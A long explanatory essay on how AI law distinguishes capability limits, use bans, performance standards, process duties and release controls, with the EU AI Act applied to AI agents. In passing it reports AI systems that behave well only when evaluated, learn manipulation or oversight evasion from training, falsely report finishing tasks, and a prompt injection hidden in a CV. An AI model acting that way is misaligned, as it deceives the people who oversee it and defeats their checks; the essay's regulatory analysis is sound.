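# Do AI laws limit what AI systems can do, or only how they are built and overseen?

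## The kinds of rule an AI law can contain

Artificial intelligence law consists of the statutes, regulations and official orders that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act, the most comprehensive AI statute so far, in 2024. California adopted Senate Bill 53, a narrower law for the largest models, in 2025. Older laws on privacy, product safety and medicine also apply to AI.

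One provision of an AI law may ban a company from selling a system that can do something dangerous, while another may allow the sale if someone has assessed, recorded and monitored the danger. Telling these provisions apart requires a few definitions.

### Models, systems and agents

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions in academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between "model" and "system" was blurred nearly everywhere. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the way those numbers fit together). A system is a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, which in early 2023 ran on the model GPT-3.5. The AI Act makes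 much the same distinction in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles: models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*).

This distinction determines who is responsible for what. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. Under the EU definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market, while a "deployer" uses a system in its own work. A "general-purpose AI model" is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products.

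An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, code or payments. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted binding definition of the term. They argue that agency comes from the tools, the permissions and the loop in which a model acts, looks at the result and acts again. On their account, an older, smaller model with write access to a database has considerable agency, while a very advanced model that only writes text has none. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act has no separate category for agents but that its existing definitions of system and model cover them.

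### Five kinds of rule and a test

A capability limit forbids anyone to build, keep or release a system that can do a specified thing, or caps how capable systems may become. Bills from late 2026 would impose such limits directly. Enacted examples are less common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that, in the jurisdictions it examined, prohibitions on what people do with a system outnumber prohibitions on what the system can do by nearly four to one.

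A use prohibition forbids a specific use of an AI system, whatever else the system can do. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions, as the industry foundation AAIF notes in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. That ban does not apply when the same software is used in other settings.

A performance standard requires a measurable result and leaves the method to the maker. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which should pass the same test as any other brake.

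A process obligation is a duty to test, document, report, log or supervise, and a company can meet it whatever its system can do. Article 9 of the AI Act, for instance, requires risk management for high-risk systems to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout each system's life.

Release control is a public authority's power to approve, delay, restrict or recall a model. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

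Most provisions can be sorted by whether a developer could comply by changing only its paperwork and supervision. If it could, the provision is a process obligation, however strict its wording. Otherwise, the system itself must be unable to do a certain thing, or must do it only within a measured limit, or the developer must not release it.

Bans on particular uses of AI don't fit the test neatly, because they often require the user to change while the system keeps all its abilities. But a regulator can interpret such a ban as also applying to the system's design. For example, the European Commission says the EU AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require developers to build safeguards into an agent.

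### One worry, five rules

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that books travel and shops online with the customer's card. The agent might spend money the customer never agreed to spend. A legislature could address that risk with five kinds of rule. The wording and numbers here are invented.

| Kind of rule | How a statute might put it | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | No one may release an agent able to complete a payment that a person has not confirmed. | Build the product so that no payment goes through without a confirmation the agent cannot supply itself, or leave payments out. |
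| Use prohibition | No one may use an agent to pay from a consumer's account. | Stop offering the product for consumer shopping. The agent can keep the ability and pay from company accounts. |
| Performance standard | In an official test, the agent may make at most one unauthorised payment in 100,000. | Reach that figure by any method, and show it in the test. |
| Process obligation | The maker must assess the risk of unauthorised payments, log every transaction and report serious losses. | Write the assessment, keep the logs, send the reports. The agent may go on making mistakes. |
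| Release control | No payment agent may go on sale until the financial regulator approves it, and the regulator may later order it off the market. | Apply, wait, and accept the answer. |

The capability limit is harder to obey than it looks, although it seems the firmest of the five. Deleting the agent's payment tool may not be enough, because an agent that can operate a browser can find a checkout page and type in a card number. The block has to sit somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as the bank's own confirmation step. The limit also has to bind the right party. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer who takes a model that anyone can download, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer built the payment agent, perhaps in an afternoon, so a limit that binds only the firm that trained the model would not cover it.

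The performance standard requires somebody to decide what "unauthorised" means when the customer's instruction was "find me somewhere nice by the sea". It also requires a lot of testing. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000 must see about 300,000 payments go through without an error. Osmond and Jego doubt that conventional testing can reliably validate agents at all, since an agent works out its steps as it goes. That seems too strong. A tester can run the same agent many thousands of times and count the bad payments without predicting the steps in any one run, though the count is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles real shopping.

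Real documents mix these kinds of rule, and the test helps sort them. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced guidance that tells organisations to place limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools, and to define checkpoints at which a human must approve. The guidance is voluntary, and it describes a process rather than a capability limit, because each organisation decides for itself where the limits and checkpoints go.

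### What older regulation suggests

Regulators faced this choice long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules, often called prescriptive, apply while the firm acts and specify the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules apply to the output. They might cap workers' exposure to a chemical, for example, and let the firm decide how to meet the cap. Management-based rules apply to planning and require the firm to look for its own hazards, write its own procedures, check that they work and keep records. Process obligations in AI law are mostly management-based.

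In their analysis, the best type of rule for a problem depends on what the government can find out at low cost. If it can measure the harm or a close proxy for it, a performance standard will generally work better than a prescriptive one, because firms will look for the least costly way to meet it. If firms are similar and their technology changes little, the regulator can choose a good method once and require every firm to use it. Where the harm is hard to measure and firms differ, neither approach works well, and the case for management-based rules is strongest.

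Meat inspection is the clearest illustration of management-based rules. American inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to identify its hazards from the moment food arrives, choose the points at which it can control them, set its own limits and keep records that inspectors can read. Management-based rules can also require very little. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required large users to plan how to use less and to have an authorised planner certify the plans, but did not require them to carry out the plans.

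Coglianese and Crum apply this theory to AI and favor management-based rules. They argue that AI products vary so much and change so fast that fixed rules will tend to miss the harms they target. For example, a law might forbid developers to use race as a variable, but the model could still learn to discriminate from postal codes. They accept a few prescriptive rules where the right answer is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions. As evidence, they cite lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food-safety rules. They also warn that firms will "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them.

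That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from fields where researchers could later measure air quality and count illnesses. If the fear is that a model will help somebody build a weapon, there are no frequent small failures to show whether the planning works, and a regulator might not discover that it has failed until a disaster happens. The argument for management-based rules is therefore stronger for shopping agents and hiring software than for the rare disasters that lead people to propose capability limits.

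### Compute thresholds

A law for the most capable models needs a way to identify them. Capability is difficult to measure directly, and impossible to measure before a model exists, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

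The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times higher, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI processor, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, about 53,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in a week, and 530,000 would reach 10^26.

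Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using this number. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company can estimate it before training starts. An outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the company's secrets. Developers have little reason to cheat, because cutting computation to stay under the threshold will usually produce a weaker model. Because computation costs money, small firms fall below the threshold.

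Training computation is still a crude measure. Heim and Koessler report that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually added only around 1 percent to the computation used. A model just under the threshold can therefore become more capable than one above it. Better algorithms also weaken the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats computation as a less direct guide to risk than capability, which is itself imperfect, and concludes that computation should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Heim and Koessler agree that it should serve as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. In the EU, the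 Commission can designate a model that the filter misses as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

Under a compute threshold of this sort, a company may lawfully use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, but it then has more duties. The threshold would become a capability limit if a law forbade training beyond it. Some proposed treaties would do this, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) uses them as a model for limiting agency itself.

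### How one kind turns into another

A process obligation that a company cannot meet works as a ban. Suppose a law required the maker of the payment agent to document exactly how its model reaches each decision. If nobody can explain the model in that much detail, the agent cannot lawfully be sold. In EU law, even missing ordinary paperwork can lead to a ban. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, an authority that finds a high-risk system without its conformity marking or technical documentation sets the provider a deadline to fix the problem. If the provider does not fix it, the authority must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system.

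Italy showed the effect in 2023, when its data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. Coglianese and Crum cite the order as a plain case of a ban on a technology, and it was one while it lasted. But OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, without being required to change what the model could do, and Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may have stayed in the model throughout. By the test above, Italy was enforcing a process obligation, with a release control as the penalty.

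A ban can also become a mere paperwork requirement if nobody can test for compliance. Schwab and colleagues observe that each kind of ban needs its own means of enforcement. A ban on a use requires somebody to police conduct, and a ban on a harmful outcome requires incident reports and liability. A ban on a capability requires an evaluation before release, based on a measurement that people trust.

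Boddy and Joseph's ceiling on agency depends on such a measurement. They would use a model's internal activity to measure how rigidly it holds its preferences, how far it operates without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal, and they would forbid development or deployment beyond a set level. They acknowledge that the method still needs empirical validation. If a legislature enacted the ceiling before then, a developer could do little more than declare that its agent fell below it, and an inspector would have only that declaration to check.

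## The practices banned by the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that the European Union considers unacceptable however well a company tests and documents them. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A ninth, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, added this ban and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and border control.

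RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces the original eight bans, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the addition. The bans use quite different criteria to define what is prohibited.

| Ban | Operative words | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people | Objective or effect, plus significant harm |
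| Exploiting vulnerability | A system that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Objective or effect, plus significant harm |
| Social scoring | A score that leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour | Effect on the person scored |
| Crime prediction | A risk assessment "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality | Purpose, and the evidence used |
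| Face databases | "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage" | Purpose, and the method of collection |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" | Place of use |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting people by their bodies "to deduce or infer their race, political opinions" and similar traits | Purpose |
| Live facial recognition by police | "'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces" | Place, user and purpose |
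| Intimate images and child abuse material | A system that "generates or manipulates" such material | Purpose, or what the system readily produces |

### What the original bans leave alone

Most of these bans allow a system to keep its abilities. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. Its provider may keep selling it. The provider can exclude workplaces and schools in the terms of use, explain the restriction in the instructions, and act if it learns that a customer is ignoring the restriction. An employer that uses the system to recognise its staff's emotions breaks the law whatever the contract says, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety.

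The wording of several bans limits what they cover. Police may not rely "solely" on a profile to predict that someone will commit a crime, but they may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Under the guidelines, this ban also does not cover predictions about places. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on inferring emotions applies only to inferences from biometric data. The ban therefore covers a camera that reads employees' faces for signs of boredom, but not software that looks for boredom in the wording of their emails.

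The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. According to the guidelines, developers may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the original eight bans, a company may therefore build and keep a system able to do everything they describe.

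Live facial recognition has the longest list of exceptions. Police may use it for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Before police can use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, their member state must pass a law allowing it, and that law may be stricter than Article 5. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, it can start using the system and request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, it must stop at once and delete what it collected.

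In a country with such a law, the ban works much like a permit system. It prohibits use outside the three purposes and imposes process obligations within them. It hardly affects the maker, because it is the only one of the nine bans that covers use but not sale. The rules differ for identifying people afterwards from recordings. The European Commission lists a system that retroactively identifies a shoplifter as high-risk, which means it is lawful with conditions.

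### Agents that sell or keep people company

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability are the most likely to affect an AI agent, since an agent that talks to people can influence what they do. For the manipulation ban to apply, a system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban on exploiting vulnerability requires the use of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation instead of such a technique, and an authority doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

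The ban on manipulative and deceptive AI does not require intent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The guidelines explain that the ban can apply to a system that picked up manipulation from its training data, or because training happened to reward it. They also treat a system as deceptive if it learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, behaves well during the evaluation and then returns to its old behaviour. Such a system may be unlawful if significant harm is reasonably likely.

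Suppose an insurer trains a sales agent to maximize sales, and the agent learns that hesitant customers buy when it falsely tells them the price will rise at midnight. This technique is deceptive and probably distorts the customers' decisions. But if the product is a 15-euro travel policy, the harm is too small to count as significant, so Article 5 does not apply. EU consumer law still applies because it does not require significant harm.

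If the agent tells the same lie to move a customer's life savings into a bad investment, the harm is significant and the ban on manipulation probably applies. If the agent singles out older customers because they are easier to confuse, then according to the guidelines, the case would fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerability instead. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance and deceptive investment schemes.

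The Act does not define significant harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victims are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will usually not qualify, although smaller harms can together be significant.

Companion agents are harder to judge. The guidelines describe a companion app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, and they present this as the kind of psychological harm that the manipulation ban addresses. The ban does not cover a second companion app, whose human-like design makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two apps could look identical in the first week of use. According to the guidelines, psychological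 harm may build up slowly and stay hidden for a while, so a provider might learn which kind of app it has made only after some users have become dependent on it.

Loneliness is presumably a common reason for wanting an artificial companion, but it does not count as a vulnerability under the second ban. Under the guidelines, it is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. The manipulation ban may still cover an agent that exploits it. Childhood does count as a vulnerability, and the guidelines' examples of exploitation include an agent that simulates emotion in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children.

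### Why the agent's design matters

The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but its guidelines explain why these two bans may require built-in safeguards. Harm only has to be reasonably likely, so an authority will ask whether the provider could have foreseen it and what the provider did to prevent it.

In one example, a wellbeing chatbot pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures, even if the provider meant well. It does not apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable measures. The provider's safeguards therefore affect whether the chatbot is lawful.

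The guidelines mention safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user control and clear information. To apply these measures, the insurer could stop rewarding the agent for sales alone, check its claims about prices before they reach the customer, and pass large investments to a human. The insurer would not have to make the agent less persuasive in general, because open and accurate persuasion is lawful however good the agent is at it.

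That is a sensible approach to a product whose behaviour its provider cannot fully predict. But the provider has to guess how much is enough, and the penalty for guessing wrong is the highest in the Act.

### Whether the ninth ban limits capability

With the ban on intimate images, the statute itself addresses safeguards. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the ban to a scandal in late 2025 over "nudified" images produced with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Renew Europe, a liberal group in the European Parliament, says in *AI omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers* (2026) that it introduced the ban as an amendment. The Commission had not proposed a ban.

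A provider may not market a system or put it into service if generating the banned material is its "intended purpose". The same applies if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating an image by accident does not break it.

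An app designed to undress strangers in photographs is unlawful because of its purpose. A general image editor is also unlawful if it readily produces such images for anyone who asks. The editor becomes lawful if its maker trains it to refuse these requests and adds an effective output filter, even though the underlying model may still be able to produce the images. It can remain lawful after a user finds an unforeseeable way past the filter, provided that the maker responds adequately.

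*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislators' reasons, states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. Building and keeping a capable model therefore remain lawful under Article 5, but the ban limits what a released product can do. A provider of a general image editor cannot comply by changing only its paperwork and supervision, because the released product has to resist producing the banned material.

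The ninth ban is the closest thing in Article 5 to a capability limit, and the first of its bans to refer explicitly to a system's capabilities. But it limits what a released system will readily do, and it requires reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. This resembles a performance standard, but the recitals do not specify an acceptable failure rate.

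A provider's responsibility for misuse is harder to judge when anyone can download its model. An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 5, but under the recitals, what a provider can reasonably do about misuse depends on how it released the system. Someone who retrains a downloaded model on sexual images has probably made a significant technical modification, and the original provider is probably not responsible for the result. Deleting a separate filter with one line of code is a much smaller modification. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not cover the new bans, so they do not settle this question.

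The ban has exceptions. Its provision on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it allows images made with the person's explicit consent and edits that reveal nothing more, such as a change of background. For child sexual abuse material, defences in national law can protect police investigations and people testing whether a system complies. Testers need this protection because a company can hardly show that its safeguards work without trying to defeat them.

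### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks any of the nine bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine is 700 million euros. Latham & Watkins date the penalties from 2 August 2025, so the original bans applied without them for the first six months.

Who enforces the bans depends on who made the model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of most providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. It also supervises systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines. National authorities handle most other cases, so they would usually supervise a start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model.

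The European Commission's overview of the Act, which covers events up to the summer of 2026, reports no fine or order under Article 5. This is weak evidence about whether the bans work. The ninth ban is only days old, a national authority might have opened a case that the overview omits, and a company that dropped a product to avoid breaking the law would leave no enforcement record.

### The case that the bans are too narrow

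García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) refers to the "limited restrictive scope" of Article 5, and Latham & Watkins call the banned uses "relatively narrow but not precisely defined". The Commission argues in its guidelines that authorities should read the bans narrowly because breaking them brings the highest fines.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects to what remains permitted. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* points to emotion recognition used on migrants and European surveillance technology that affects people outside the EU. It warns that a "headline ban" on intimate images should not distract from the safeguards the same law delayed. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) adds that legislators rushed the new ban through and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing Article 5.

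Article 5 was meant to work alongside other rules. According to the guidelines, most systems that escape a ban through one of its exceptions will count as high-risk and must meet the duties for that category, while consumer, privacy and discrimination law continue to apply. The legislators also had to justify each ban as a proportionate limit on the freedom to conduct a business and, for the ninth ban, on freedom of expression. They can also extend the list. They added the ninth ban while considering the Omnibus, which went from proposal to adoption in under eight months.

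This reply is convincing for the insurer's false deadline, which consumer law already covers. It is much weaker for emotion recognition at a border, which Article 5 does not ban. The high-risk duties meant to govern that use will not apply until 2 December 2027.

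## The EU's requirements for high-risk systems, applied to agents

The AI Act lets companies sell high-risk systems if the provider meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the deployer meets those in Article 26. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to these systems. Since the Act has no separate category for agents, the provider of a high-risk agent has the same duties as the provider of any other high-risk system.

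### How an agent becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk and does not profile people, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

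Whether the high-risk requirements apply to an agent depends on what it is used for, not how it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may have the same architecture, but the first must meet every high-risk requirement, while the second has only transparency duties.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider defines through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system, such as an all-purpose agent, as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude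 hiring, for example, if the company's advertising showed a manager using the agent to sort job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities to apply the rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

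A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. One sale is enough to qualify, and later copies of the same system are also exempt. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.) Few companies are likely to leave an agent's design unchanged for years, and replacing the underlying model with a newer one would probably end the exemption. But the rule gives companies a reason to delay improvements.

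### One hiring agent, article by article

Suppose a software company sells a hiring agent to a supermarket chain. The agent reads job applications, looks up information with tools it selects, ranks the candidates, and sends out interview invitations and rejections. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the agent is high-risk. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

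| Article | What the software company must do | Would paperwork be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify risks such as unfair rejection, reduce them to an acceptable level and test the agent before sale | Often, unless testing finds a risk that only a redesign can reduce |
| 10, data | Use training, validation and test data of adequate quality, and look for bias | No, if the data are poor |
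| 11, documentation | Describe the agent fully enough for an authority to judge whether it complies | Yes |
| 12, logs | Make the agent record its operations automatically | No, but the change is small |
| 13, transparency | Enable the supermarket to interpret the rankings and use them properly | Mostly |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the agent | No |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach suitable accuracy and protect the agent against faults and attacks | No |

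Article 9 looks a little like a performance standard, but one whose thresholds the company sets itself. The company must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*. It might let the agent wrongly reject one suitable candidate in fifty, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue that this was too many. The company also carries out its own conformity assessment, the check required before a sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

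Article 10 works best when a company can inspect all its data in advance. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that agents keep collecting data as they work. The hiring agent might read a candidate's old social media posts, which nobody at the company has checked for quality or bias. The company could still check whether equally qualified applicants from different groups receive similar rankings. The Act exceptionally lets it use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

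Gardhouse and Oueslati also doubt that Article 15's accuracy requirement suits tasks with no single correct output, and ranking applicants is such a task. Here too the company can measure something useful by submitting the same CV under two different names and counting how often the ranking changes.

The security requirement affects the design more. An applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank it first, which is called prompt injection. Gardhouse and Oueslati complain that the Act's list of attacks omits prompt injection. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, and the doctored CV seems to be one.

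Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is no protection, because the model may not follow the instruction. The company has to withhold permission to delete them. In their example, an agent that summarises email can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything. The hiring agent needs to send messages, but the company can restrict it to applicants' addresses and approved templates. Such restrictions limit what the agent can do, although the company chooses them and the underlying model keeps all its abilities.

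The supermarket's duties under Article 26 are almost entirely procedural. It must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers and, according to INNOQ's *Article 26*, keep the logs for at least six months. The supermarket must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that private employers do not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, a duty the Act mainly places on public bodies.

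### The duty to make the agent stoppable

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, and has to give overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

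A program that only scores applicants can meet this requirement easily, because a recruiter who distrusts the scores can ignore them. But the hiring agent also sends messages. Suppose it has 400 to send, and after 200 a recruiter notices that it is rejecting everyone with a foreign degree. The stop button prevents the remaining 200 messages from going out, but the first 200 applicants already have their rejections. Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that an agent that places orders or carries out transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to.

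The company can create a safe state by changing when the agent's work takes effect. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate agents on two five-level scales, one for how much they do without a person and the other for what they can affect. The top level of the second scale includes actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Drafts and pending records are one level lower. If the hiring agent can only queue messages for a recruiter to release, the recruiter can stop the agent halfway through, before any applicant has heard anything.

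Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses, from escalation, where it pauses when it judges that it needs help. Escalation is quicker but offers less protection because it relies on the agent, whereas a checkpoint in the mail server works whatever the agent reports. Nannini and colleagues argue that a model may learn to evade oversight if training rewarded evasion, and that instructions may not stop it. They also cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

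As Nannini and colleagues read Article 14, a person can sometimes review an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, unless the risk assessment shows that an irreversible action would leave too much risk. Rejecting a job applicant probably needs approval beforehand, because a good candidate may take another job before anyone notices the mistake. To keep approval from slowing everything down, Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The agent could continue reading new applications while the rejections wait.

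A recruiter with 400 messages to release before lunch may approve them all without reading them. The Act requires overseers to be competent and aware of this tendency, but it can't ensure that they read each message. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

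Article 14 is more than a process obligation, because the stop control has to work. But the only limit it puts on the agent's abilities is that the agent must not be able to continue after someone has stopped it.

### Open-ended purposes and long supply chains

Unlike the hiring agent, a general office assistant has no obvious purpose. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, considers an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. It concludes that somebody must then be the provider of a high-risk system.

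Under the draft guidelines, the provider would be the assistant's maker if it had not consistently excluded high-risk uses. If it had, the responsibility could pass to the employer, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The employer would then have to test and document software it did not build. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, information about known limitations and technical access. But a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to help. Cautious makers will presumably add such a clause, and a customer that ignores it will have to meet all the provider's duties without a right to that help.

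Osmond and Jego call the Act's reliance on a fixed purpose its "foundational flaw" and argue that the distinction between provider and deployer collapses when several components make up an agent. The second criticism is too strong, since Article 25 has a rule for moving the provider's role from one firm to another. But that rule may give the role to the firm that knows least about the system, which is a more practical problem.

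The hiring agent also depends on a model developer and on companies that supply tools such as calendars. Article 25 requires the agent's provider to have a written agreement with each of these suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

This arrangement fails if an agent finds new tools while it is running. Suppose the hiring agent finds a background-check service online and starts using it. The software company has no agreement with that service and has never assessed its risks. Nannini and colleagues accept that an agent may choose freely from a documented catalogue of tools that the provider has tested. The safest way for the company to comply is to block all other tools, which again limits what the agent can do.

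### The claim that some agents cannot comply

The company assesses the agent before selling it, but the agent may behave differently a year later. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. EU product law developed this idea for separate events such as software updates, as Nannini and colleagues note, but an agent can change gradually without any update.

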